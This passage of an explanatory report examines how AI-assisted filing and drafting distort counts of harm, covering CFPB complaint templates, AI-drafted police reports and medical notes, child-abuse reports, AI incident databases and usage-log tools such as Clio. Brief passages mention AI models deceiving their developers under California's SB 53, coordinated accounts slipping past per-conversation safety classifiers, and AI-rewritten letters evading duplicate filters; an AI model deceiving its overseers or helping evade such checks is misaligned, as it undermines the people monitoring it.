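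Even the number of confirmed vulnerabilities is a poor measure of whether curl is becoming less safe. In spring 2026 the project was receiving twice as many reports as in 2025 and confirming at least three times the share of them, so it was confirming more than six times as many vulnerabilities. It had published 188 in nearly thirty years by May 2026, and *curl 8.23.0*, the announcement of a release later that year, gives a total of 239. But people were searching harder, with better tools, for flaws that could have been there for years, and no user has ever run into many of the problems that AI finds.

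The maintainers also became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent them 45 suspected vulnerabilities. They confirmed five (11%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. The 11% is not directly comparable with the earlier 15%, because some of the 36 bugs might have counted as minor vulnerabilities a year before.

### Better counts and worse trends

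If most harm used to go unreported, cheaper filing should bring the number of reports closer to the true number of cases. In the bank example, when filing cost $50, the regulator missed 10,000 of the 11,000 overcharged customers. Their $20 claims total $200,000, as much as the 1,000 serious claims combined, so the regulator was missing half of the money at stake.

The old complaints were not necessarily the most serious ones either. The example assumes filing takes everyone the same effort, but a retired lawyer might find it easy to write a complaint over $20, while someone who struggles with written English might give up on $200. Schmitz and colleagues note that obstacles mainly deter people who are poorer, less comfortable with technology or otherwise vulnerable. Harris says AI helps some vulnerable people and people with language or literacy difficulties to use the financial ombudsman.

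Some groups are underrepresented in current complaints data. People who arrange their own social care in England make up an estimated 23% of care users but submit disproportionately few complaints, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Ombudsman calls for reform of adult care complaints in annual review*. If assistants encouraged more of them to complain, the ombudsman could learn about problems it now rarely hears of.

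This is a strong argument that easier reporting brings the number of reports closer to the true level of harm, but the trend in reports can become a less accurate guide to the trend in harm at the same time. In the invented figures below, harm falls by 10% a year while the reporting rate rises from 5% to 20%, and no reports are spurious.

| Year | Real events | Reporting rate | Reports | Events missed |
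|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 10% | 900 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 15% | 1,215 | 6,885 |
| 4 | 7,290 | 20% | 1,458 | 5,832 |

Each year the overseer misses fewer events, both in number and as a share of the total. Yet reports nearly triple while harm falls by 27%. The fourth year's total is a better measure of that year's harm because it includes more of the events. But the first year's total is still as incomplete as it was, and the overseer can't go back and ask people why they stayed silent. Anyone who compares the two totals directly will conclude that a successful policy has failed.

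Easier reporting helps most where few victims report, but that is also where a rise in reports can most overstate a rise in harm. If 80% of victims already report, the total can rise by at most a quarter without an increase in harm or spurious reports. If only 4.8% report, as in Anderson's study of mass-market fraud, it can rise to almost 21 times its original level. It is therefore difficult to tell from the total alone how much of the recent surge in complaints to the CFPB reflects more harm.

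Comparisons would become reliable again if the reporting rate settled at a new level, even a much higher one. An overseer could then treat the years of rapid change as a break in the data and start a new series. But AI use is still growing and the tools are still improving, so the rate may keep changing for years. If reports suddenly levelled off, that could also mislead an overseer, because harm might have stabilised or might be falling while a larger share of victims reported it.

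## The surge in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The CFPB received 1,657,600 complaints in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025. The bureau partly blames AI for this fourfold rise. Its complaint database is unusually good for testing that claim because it covers many financial products and, until August 2026, included the text of many complaints. The evidence suggests that people copying the same letters account for much more of the surge than people writing new ones with a chatbot, although AI may have helped to produce or submit some of the copies.

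### Where the growth came from

Credit reporting made up 88% of complaints in 2025, according to the CFPB. Most were about Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three nationwide credit reporting agencies, which record how people repay their debts and sell the records to lenders. In 2023 the share was 79%, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Annual Report Sees Continued Increase in Consumer Reporting Complaints* (2024). Credit reporting therefore accounts for about 90% of the increase in complaints between 2023 and 2025.

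Complaints were growing before chatbots, nearly tripling from 352,400 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021. They grew by about 29% a year until 2023, then roughly doubled in each of the next two years.

The number of people complaining is much smaller than the number of complaints. A consumer can complain about up to four companies in one session, and each counts as a separate complaint. About 5.1 million of the 2025 complaints were about the three big credit reporting agencies. If everyone had named all three, those complaints would have come from 1.7 million sessions.

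In its report on 2025, the CFPB wrote that language models and AI agents "empower bad actors to flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions". It added that fraudulent complaints make it harder to monitor risk in financial markets and decide where to act. But the bureau did not estimate how many complaints involved AI. The only source it cited on AI's role was its own January 2023 report, published within about two months of ChatGPT's release.

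The bureau also blames credit repair businesses and social media influencers, while consumer groups say people are complaining about real errors. These explanations can overlap. For example, a credit repair business could use AI to rewrite a letter found on TikTok for a customer whose credit report is wrong.

### Copied letters

The fraud researcher Frank McKenna compared the texts of all 3,837,184 complaints that the bureau had published with a narrative, meaning the consumer's description of what happened. The complaints date from March 2015 to July 2026. He first replaced dates, sums of money and other numbers with fixed markers, so that "They took $40" and "They took $90" would count as the same text. He found that 43% of the narratives exactly matched at least one other. The share rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 59.3% in 2025.

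An exact match doesn't always mean that two people used the same letter. Someone who sends one complaint to all three agencies creates three identical texts, and very short complaints can match by chance. McKenna's stricter test largely avoids both problems by leaving out texts under 200 characters, grouping those at least 82% alike, and counting only groups that appear in at least three states on at least three dates. By this test, 54% of the longer narratives from 2025 were template complaints, meaning they shared source text with many others.

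The same measure was 0.7% in 2015, passed 10% in 2020 and reached 36% in 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can have caused almost none of the growth up to then. The most common template, a letter about privacy rights that accounts for 93,287 complaints, dates from April 2022. Chatbots could have contributed to the later rise from 36% to 54%.

McKenna published the analysis himself and prepared it with an AI model, Claude Fable 5, though he gives the complaint numbers for his examples so that others can check them. The narratives cover only 22.4% of complaints, because CFPB's *Disclosure of Consumer Complaint Narrative Data* (2015) required the consumer's consent to publish them. People who consent may be more or less likely than others to use templates.

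Companies' decisions also affected which complaints McKenna could see. According to Pluta's *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* (2026), the bureau published a narrative only after the company had confirmed that the writer was a customer. The bureau did not publish complaints that companies returned as suspected fraud. If those complaints relied on templates more than the published ones did, McKenna's figures are too low.

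A shared template doesn't prove that a claim is false. Two of the 150 most copied letters are versions of a sample letter from the FTC, with the word "dispute" changed to "delete". A real victim of identity theft may copy a letter because it seems to come from someone who knows the law.

### Credit repair and viral scripts

Credit repair businesses charge people to improve their credit scores, often by getting negative entries removed from their credit reports. This is legitimate if the entries are wrong. In credit washing, the business or its customer disputes accurate entries as errors or identity theft until the credit reporting agency deletes them.

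Section 605B of the Fair Credit Reporting Act helps to explain the appeal of these complaints. Once a consumer submits an identity theft report, the credit reporting agency has four business days to block the disputed information. McKenna found 52 complaint narratives that cited this rule in 2015 and 140,101 in 2025. Across all years, 74% of the narratives citing the rule belonged to a group of at least 10 similar letters.

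Some letters show signs of a commercial sender. One includes the words "CLIENT NAME" where software should have inserted a customer's name, and 70,169 narratives include an unprompted statement that no third party was involved. Mass-produced dispute letters also predate chatbots. In 2014 a Texas credit repair company paid a $2.35 million judgment after sending more than a million letters containing fabricated statements.

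McKenna argues that the strategy works, because 45.8% of template complaints led to non-monetary relief, such as a corrected or deleted entry, compared with 20.6% of other complaints. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of templates. The three big agencies were the target of 90% of template complaints but only 40% of the others, and credit reporting companies grant this kind of relief more often than banks do. If the three agencies granted it in 40% of cases and other companies in 10%, then 37% of template complaints and 22% of the others would lead to relief even if templates had no effect.

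Social media can spread a letter much faster than a credit repair business can recruit customers. One letter misquotes a 1926 Missouri court case to argue that a debt does not exist. It had circulated for about twenty years before it appeared in a TikTok video in November 2024. In 2025, people filed 28,263 complaints that used its wording, which was 88% of all the complaints with that wording that McKenna found.

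On 16 January 2025 the CFPB announced a case against Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App. Another template complaint, this one about Cash App, appeared that day, and the CFPB received 9,793 copies the next day. Payment companies traced more than 61,000 complaints to a campaign that sold complaint templates for Cash App and Zelle, another payment service, and falsely promised automatic payouts. For comparison, the CFPB received 102,900 complaints about money transfers, payment services and virtual currencies in all of 2025.

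### How much AI could explain

McKenna found 103 narratives, about one in 37,000, that still contained a chatbot's opening line, such as "Sure, I can help you with that". These confirm that people submit AI-written complaints, but the true number must be much higher because most users would delete such a line.

Liang and colleagues estimate that AI wrote about 15% of sentences in complaints in August 2023 and 18% a year later. As a rough calculation, if the same shares applied to all complaints in those years, the number of AI-assisted complaints would have risen from about 250,000 in 2023 to 560,000 in 2024. That would be about a fifth of the total increase, and some people who used AI would have complained anyway. But the estimates may miss text from newer models, and they don't cover the larger increase in 2025.

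The spread of templates makes it unlikely that complaints written individually by AI caused most of the growth in 2025. Two strangers who asked a chatbot for a letter would rarely get texts that were 82% alike. However, AI could have written a letter once for thousands of people to copy. McKenna suspects that AI wrote one such letter, which describes identity theft disrupting "the quiet humdrum of everyday life" and appears word for word in 5,097 complaints.

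AI could also help someone disguise copies of a letter. In one group of 9,617 letters citing section 605B, 9,345 have unique wording, probably because software rewrote the same letter to get past duplicate filters. McKenna links the acceleration in 2024 and 2025 to this kind of rewriting. Such rewriting doesn't always require a language model, since one letter in the database seems to come from a simple program that replaced words with clumsy synonyms.

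An agent could submit thousands of letters copied word for word, and the text wouldn't show that an agent had sent them. The bureau could look for signs of agents in its records of sessions, internet addresses and timing, but it doesn't seem to have published such an analysis.

### Growth in other products

AI assistants are just as available to someone with a mortgage problem as to someone with a bad credit score. If easier writing were the main cause of the surge, complaints should have risen sharply for products where credit repair businesses have little to gain. The CFPB compares complaints in 2025 with the monthly average for 2023 and 2024:

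| Type of complaint | Change in 2025 | Known complication |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic money transfers | +1,317% | Cash App and Zelle scripts |
| Debts the consumer did not recognise | +240% | Many concern credit reports |
| Credit reporting | +182% | Credit repair |
| Vehicle repossession | +124% | – |
| Checking accounts | +69% | Spike after enforcement announcements |
| General-purpose credit cards | +38% | Many concern credit reports |
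| Trouble paying a mortgage | +8% | – |

Complaints about mortgage payments, which rose 8%, are probably the best comparison, because deleting an entry from a credit report doesn't fix a payment problem. Easier filing could have raised these complaints by more than 8% if payment problems became less common. But for it to have raised them by 182%, as much as credit reporting complaints rose, payment problems would have had to fall by about 62%. This seems unlikely, so most of the growth in credit reporting complaints probably has a cause specific to credit reporting. AI could be part of that cause if credit repair businesses use it more than mortgage borrowers do.

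The rise in complaints about repossession suggests that some harm really increased. A chatbot makes it no easier to complain about a repossessed car than about a mortgage payment, so the gap between 124% and 8% more likely reflects what happened to borrowers than how they wrote their complaints.

Harm from credit reporting may also have increased. The National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) says that errors can cost a family thousands of dollars in extra interest or lose someone a job. The three big credit reporting agencies closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024, according to the CFPB. This is weak evidence of more errors, because agencies can delete accurate entries and companies used different definitions of relief. Without an independent count of errors in credit reports,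 nobody can say how much of the surge represents real harm.

Monetary relief to consumers rose by only 12%, from $93.5 million in 2024 to about $105 million in 2025, while complaints rose by 108% (WTOP, 2026). Credit reporting complaints produced only $2.1 million of the 2025 relief, so the surge in templated complaints can't have affected that total much. The small rise in relief might mean that financial losses grew far less than complaints, but it might also reflect weaker enforcement, as former CFPB staff suspect.

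### Who identifies the fraud

One credit reporting agency, which the CFPB does not name, returned at least 422,800 of the 469,800 complaints that companies sent back for suspected fraud in 2025.

If complaints were evenly divided among the three big agencies, one agency would have treated about 25% of its complaints as suspected fraud, compared with at most 1.4% at the other two. People often send the same letter to all three, so such a large gap is probably due more to the agencies' policies than to differences in the complaints. That agency may be rejecting valid complaints, or the other two may be accepting fraudulent ones.

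This agency's returns also distort the trend. Companies gave an administrative response, which returns a complaint instead of resolving it, to 84,300 complaints in 2024 and 540,800 in 2025, or 3% and 9% of the complaints they received. Without this agency's fraud returns, the 2025 share would have been about 2%. The public database omits these returns, so a change of policy at one company can remove hundreds of thousands of complaints from it.

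### The 2026 changes to the portal

On 4 February 2026 the bureau added warnings to its online complaint form. They tell consumers to dispute errors with a credit reporting agency first and wait 45 days before complaining to the CFPB, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Consumers must also certify that they have done so. According to Native Finance's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes*, the bureau will stop processing a complaint if the agency says that the consumer did not dispute the error first, so an agency can end a complaint about itself.

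Lawyers and consumer groups disagree about who has to follow the February rules. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* describes them as limited to complaints about credit reporting agencies. The National Consumer Law Center says the notices appear before complaints about any product, including mortgages.

The bureau announced further changes on 24 June. People who create an online account must now verify a mobile phone number as well as an email address, and third parties must disclose their involvement. The bureau also gave companies new instructions on how to classify their responses. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes the changes as one of the most significant revisions to the complaint system since it opened in 2011.

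Industry groups argue that the portal had become a way around the legal process for disputing credit reports. National Mortgage News reports that the bureau required credit reporting agencies to treat complaints as disputes and investigate each one, so large numbers of copied letters created a lot of work. Lenders also want credit reports to include accurate information about missed payments. Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026) predicts fewer meritless complaints and data that better reflect reality.

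Consumer groups object that the new rules will also deter people with genuine complaints. They point out that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require anyone to contact a credit reporting agency first. After the June announcement, the National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* criticised the bureau for alleging widespread abuse without providing evidence.

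McKenna's analysis supplies some of that evidence, but it does not show that the new checks will stop the right people. A business that files hundreds of complaints can easily tick a box and may be able to obtain phone numbers, while a person without a mobile phone may give up. WTOP reported that by early May 2026 complaints were still on pace to exceed the 2025 total, so the February warnings had not reversed the growth.

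On 14 August the CFPB stopped publishing new narratives, calling them one-sided, unverified and unrepresentative. Pluta replies that companies could publish their side next to each narrative, and that the bureau had never presented complaints as a representative sample. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, Jacobs (2026) describes using the narratives as a reporter to find wider problems. The narratives already published remain public, but outsiders can no longer repeat McKenna's analysis on new complaints or estimate how many new complaints involve AI.

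### Why the series breaks again

The 2026 changes affect different parts of the data, so an analyst can't treat them as a single break:

| Date | Change | Data affected |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Warnings, certification and 45-day wait | Number and timing of complaints |
| June 2026 | Phone verification | Number of complaints about all products |
| June 2026 | New instructions for classifying responses | Relief rates |
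| June 2026 | Backlog includes only complaints that have waited over 30 days | Size of the backlog |
| August 2026 | No new narratives | Analysis of complaint texts |

If complaints now fall, it will be impossible to tell from the total alone whether the new checks stopped spurious complaints or genuine ones. For example, the bureau might have received 400,000 genuine complaints and 600,000 spurious ones a year before the total halved to 500,000. If the checks stopped 500,000 spurious complaints and no genuine ones, the genuine share would rise from 40% to 80%. If they stopped 300,000 spurious complaints and 200,000 genuine ones, the share would stay at 40% and half of the genuine complaints would be missing from the data.

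Mortgage complaints could help distinguish these cases. Phone verification applies to complaints about any product, but credit repair businesses have little reason to complain about mortgage payments. If those complaints also fell sharply after June 2026, verification would probably be deterring people with real problems, unless mortgage problems had become less common at the same time.

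## AI-drafted official records and incident databases

A regulator that doubts a complaint can check it against a professional's record, such as a police report or a doctor's note. Overseers often treat these records as ground truth and count them to produce statistics on crime and disease. AI now drafts some of these records. An officer or doctor still signs the record but may not have written most of it, and the recording the AI worked from may no longer exist when someone wants to check the record.

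### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, sells a tool called Draft One that writes the narrative part of a police report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. The officer stops recording, and the software uploads and transcribes the audio.
2. The officer enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether anyone was arrested.
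3. The software suggests details that may be missing, and the officer can type or dictate more.
4. A language model writes a narrative, usually of 200 to 800 words, with bracketed gaps where it lacked information.
5. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that it matches their memory, and submits it.

The model drafts the report from recorded speech and does not use the video. If an officer shoves someone and nobody mentions it, the shove won't appear in the draft unless the officer adds it. Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they are doing and to repeat what people tell them. This probably makes the drafts more complete, but it also puts the officer's interpretation into the recording, which an investigator would later use to check the report.

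*How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes tests at Carnegie Mellon University of three kinds of generative AI for drafting police reports. In one assault case, the AI's input recorded that the victim was not taken to a medical facility but gave no reason. The AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. Anyone using such reports to study whether police get help for victims would attribute what may have been a police failure to the victim's choice.

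The Carnegie Mellon researchers also asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text and nothing depended on the result, so officers on duty might do better. Absurd errors are easier to catch. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a Utah report in which an officer turned into a frog, an error caused by *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background.

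Axon's safeguards for Draft One mostly test whether officers have read the draft. A department can have the software insert ridiculous sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. It can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, but moving words around counts as a change. An officer could pass both checks and still leave in an invented detail, such as a knife that was never there.

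AI assistance can also improve police reports. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) tested a different system. Experts compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which were written with its help, and the assisted reports scored significantly higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97). But better terminology does not make a report more accurate, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI drafting changes the number or type of crimes police record.

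Coded fields may matter more than narratives here, because crime statistics rely heavily on them. Axon is developing a second tool, Form One, that fills in these fields. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested it for seven months. Techdirt, citing records obtained by Forbes, reports that Form One got names and number plates wrong even when they were clear in the footage. One officer wrote that a form now took three minutes instead of 30 seconds. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

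### What happens to the first draft

If a police report contains a false statement, an investigator will want to know whether the officer or the AI introduced it. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Draft One, Axon's AI tool for drafting police reports, made it almost impossible to find out. The first draft disappeared once the officer had copied the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager said the company designed it this way to avoid "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

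Axon has since added an option to keep the first draft, but it is off by default. Where a department turns it on, an investigator can compare the first draft with the final report and see what the officer changed. Axon still doesn't store the notes that the officer typed or dictated in step 3; the log shows only that there were some. If the first draft mentions a knife and nobody on the recording does, an investigator can't tell from the stored records whether the officer put it in the notes or the AI made it up.

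Since January 2026, section 13663 of the California Penal Code has required police reports written wholly or partly with AI to disclose that fact and name the program. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI processed. Utah requires a disclaimer and a certificate of accuracy but does not require agencies to keep the first draft, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's review of 2025. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse AI-assisted narratives.

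Disclosure also determines whether anyone can study the effects. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida requires a disclosure line in each report, so it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months by searching for "Draft One". Lafayette did not require one and told EFF that it could not produce a list of its Draft One reports. Axon's current guide describes a department-wide usage report, which should make such reports easier to find. But many departments trying the tool do not disclose its use, according to Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025), which draws on reporting by Mother Jones.

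Even a complete list of AI-drafted reports would not allow a fair comparison with other reports. By default, Draft One does not work for felonies or for incidents that led to an arrest. In a department that kept those settings, AI-drafted reports would describe milder incidents than other reports, whatever effect the AI had on the writing.

### Clinical notes and recorded diagnoses

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studies one such scribe, Abridge, at a large US health network. Abridge transcribes the conversation, combines it with earlier notes and existing diagnoses, and writes a structured note. Software then checks the note for claims that the transcript does not support. The doctor can compare the note with the transcript, edit it and sign it.

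Doctors who used the AI's text left an average of 83% of it unchanged. The signed note becomes part of the patient's record, but the network keeps the audio and transcript for only 30 days. An insurer that questions a diagnosis two months later can't check what the patient said. Some other AI scribes may not store recordings or transcripts at all. GAO says this may limit independent checks on accuracy.

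Doctors who use AI scribes record more diagnoses. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky's *Policy brief* (2025) on scribes and billing cites a 14% increase per visit at Riverside Health in Virginia, counting only diagnoses that affect insurers' payments. Abridge, which sells AI scribes, published that figure. At Texas Oncology, the average rose from 3.0 to 4.1 diagnoses per visit.

This can happen without patients being sicker or doctors cheating. Dai and colleagues explain that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions, which a scribe picks up from the conversation. The record becomes more complete, but it can mislead anyone tracking a disease through diagnosis codes. If the true number of patients with diabetes fell by 5% while doctors recorded a 14% larger share of the cases they saw, recorded cases would rise by about 8%.

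More complete records can also make care look better than it is. Suppose a hospital records 10,000 patients with heart failure, of whom 500 die within a year, a death rate of 5%. With a scribe, it records another 1,400 mild cases that it would otherwise have missed, and none of those patients die. The death rate falls to 4.4%, although the hospital has treated everyone as before.

Some AI scribes leave things out of medical notes. *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026), from the medical coding trade site HCC Buddy, describes a pilot in which reviewers checked 356 AI-drafted notes. Accidental omissions were the most frequent type of error, at 18%. The number of recorded diagnoses may therefore rise or fall depending on whether the scribe misses more than the doctor used to.

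### Whether higher bills mean sicker patients

US doctors grade visits by complexity from level 1 to level 5, and insurers pay more for higher levels. Upcoding means billing for more complexity than the care justified. Doctors' output is measured in relative value units, which give a long, complex visit more weight than a short, simple one.

Aslim and colleagues compared 1,868 doctors before and after they gained access to Abridge, using those still waiting as a control group. Access led to five or six more visits per doctor per month and about three more visits at levels 4 and 5. Output rose by about 35 units a month. The paper describes this as 21% of the earlier average of 226.8, but it is about 15%.

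The extra visits don't seem to explain the whole increase. Even if all six earned 2.80 units each, the value of a long, complex visit, and three existing visits moved up from 1.30 to 2.80, the total would be about 21 units. The rest could come from procedures, or from visits that doctors now bill at level 5 instead of level 4, which would not change the count of complex visits. Aslim and colleagues argue that the increase reflects care that doctors really provided, because scribes record visits more fully. This is plausible, but they infer it from how scribes work rather than from a measure of how ill the patients were.

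Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues did adjust for illness in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (2026). They analysed 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California San Francisco and found a much smaller effect. Doctors with a scribe billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week, or about 8 a month. Insurers did not reject more of their claims. Holmgren and colleagues say further research must establish whether the increase reflects more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

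Their adjustment used the Charlson index, which scores patients by their serious illnesses. Researchers usually calculate it from recorded diagnoses, so if scribes lead doctors to record more diagnoses, the same patients will look sicker. The adjustment could then count some of the scribe's effect on billing as an effect of illness. This weakness matters for all research of this kind.

Insurers suspect that AI is inflating bills. Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million* reports on an analysis of claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield plans with about 62 million members. The analysis linked $663 million in inpatient spending over three years to AI coding tools, and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending to more aggressive coding. However, these insurers have an interest in paying less, and bills at hospitals that use AI could be rising for other reasons.

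Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* reports that six health systems that had adopted AI scribes billed more high-level visits in 2024 than in 2018. The timing is hard to interpret because few doctors had an AI scribe for most of that period. Trilliant Health thinks fuller documentation is the likely explanation.

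A randomised trial covering 66 practitioners and more than 71,000 notes offers some support for the more favourable view. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of such studies, reports that compliance with the rules for billing diagnoses improved in the trial, which suggests that some of the additional codes are justified. The trial doesn't show what happens when a hospital buys a scribe to raise its revenue.

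Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically reduced many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports them, according to Dai and colleagues. This adds a second distortion to the data. Complexity could appear to fall in late 2025 if researchers use the levels that insurers paid for, but keep rising if they use the levels that doctors billed. According to Axios, insurers and hospitals agree that coding has intensified, particularly in 2025, but good data for that year are still lacking.

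### Automated reports of child abuse material

Software can also file reports without anyone drafting them. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for child sexual abuse material. US law requires online companies to report such material when they learn of it, but does not require them to look for it. Companies that do look usually compute a digital fingerprint of each image and compare it with those of known abuse images. A match can trigger a report automatically.

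The total therefore depends on which companies scan and how they file. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, of which Facebook and Instagram submitted about 29.3 million (81%). In 2024 the total fell 43% to 20.5 million, partly because NCMEC had begun to let companies combine related reports, for example when many users shared the same viral image. NCMEC counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024, 19% below the 2023 total. Meta had also begun to encrypt private messages by default on Facebook, which limits what it can scan. Both changes can lower the number of reports without any fall in abuse.

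One company can create a trend in abuse reports, as Amazon did with those connected to generative AI. NCMEC counted 4,700 such reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data collected for training AI models and found matches with known images. These were mostly existing images, but the rise could be misread as offenders using AI to make far more abuse images. According to NCMEC, Amazon did not say where the images came from, so the police could do little with the reports.

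Offenders make abuse images with AI, and the problem may well be growing. To measure any growth, an analyst would have to separate reports about AI-generated images from reports about training data, and use only reports from companies whose scanning had not changed.

### Counting AI incidents from the news

Researchers and policymakers also want to know how often AI itself causes harm. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, collects cases that people submit, mostly as news articles. Its editors decide whether each article describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. Its software searches a large feed of news articles for AI-related harms and hazards, then groups articles about the same event.

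Both databases depend on a journalist hearing about an incident and finding it worth a story. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. AI probably did cause more harm, since many more people were using it, but journalists were also writing much more about AI, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed to the rise. Coverage could also fall as incidents become familiar. The first lawyer to cite a court case invented by a chatbot made international news, but later cases may not be reported even in local papers.

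A count of incidents also weights every incident equally, so a wrongful arrest and a scam with thousands of victims may each count as one. The databases are more useful for finding out what kinds of harm occur than for measuring how much occurs. A regulator that had never considered voice-cloning fraud could learn about it from a single entry.

### Mandatory incident reports

Some governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents, so a case no longer has to reach the news to be recorded. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

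| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases |
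| New York RAISE Act | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authority |
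| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

These reports should depend less on media attention, but they cover far fewer harms than the news does. The AI Incident Database could plausibly include a case in which someone lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam. That case would not normally meet California's threshold, however many other people lost money in the same way. The two totals can therefore move in opposite directions and both be correct.

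Outsiders can't yet judge how well the mandatory systems work. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish anonymised summaries until January 2027. There seems to be no official public count of the reports companies filed in 2026, or any assessment of their quality.

When the numbers appear, small ones will be hard to interpret. A company that files no reports may have had no incidents, missed the ones it had, or decided they fell below the threshold. The rule on deception is especially difficult because a company has to catch its model deceiving it before it can report anything. A company that monitors its models closely could file more reports than a careless competitor with a more dangerous model.

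## What AI companies can learn from their own usage logs

An AI company must notice an incident before it can report it, and its usage logs are an obvious place to look. The logs also contain many questions that people would once have typed into a search engine. About one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT seeks information, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

In principle, conversations are more informative than searches. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Penny for Your Prompts* that search queries are usually short, while chatbot users describe their symptoms, legal problems and personal circumstances at length. A search for "bailiff letter" could come from a debtor, a landlord or a law student, but a conversation about one would usually make clear which. However, anyone can use Google Trends, whereas a few companies hold the conversation logs and decide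 what to publish.

### From conversations to published totals

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude, without having staff read the conversations. It works in five steps:

1. Take a sample of conversations.
2. Have a language model answer set questions about each one, such as what task the user wants help with, and leave out private details.
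3. Turn the answers into embeddings and group those with similar meanings.
4. Discard any group with too few conversations or accounts. Have a model write a title and summary for each remaining group, then remove any group whose summary still contains private information.
5. Arrange the groups in a hierarchy and count the conversations in each.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, so its accuracy on them may be lower. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, cheap enough to repeat every week.

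When Anthropic's safety team looks for misuse, it keeps the small groups and can link the results to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier checking them one at a time would have missed the pattern. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated, and banned them.

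Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers. Claude scored each conversation for how concerning it was, and the researchers looked for groups of conversations where the scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and questions about Dungeons & Dragons combat, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This check treats Claude's score as ground truth, so it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

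Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and other companies have published similar research. OpenAI published *How people are using ChatGPT* in September 2025. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.65 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026. Google's software removed personal details, summarised and grouped the interactions, and discarded any group with fewer than 10 users. It then matched the remaining groups to official lists of occupations and household activities.

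Clio and ATLAS combine several safeguards that should rarely all fail at once. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Calliope*, describe a Google method with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy:

**Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ**

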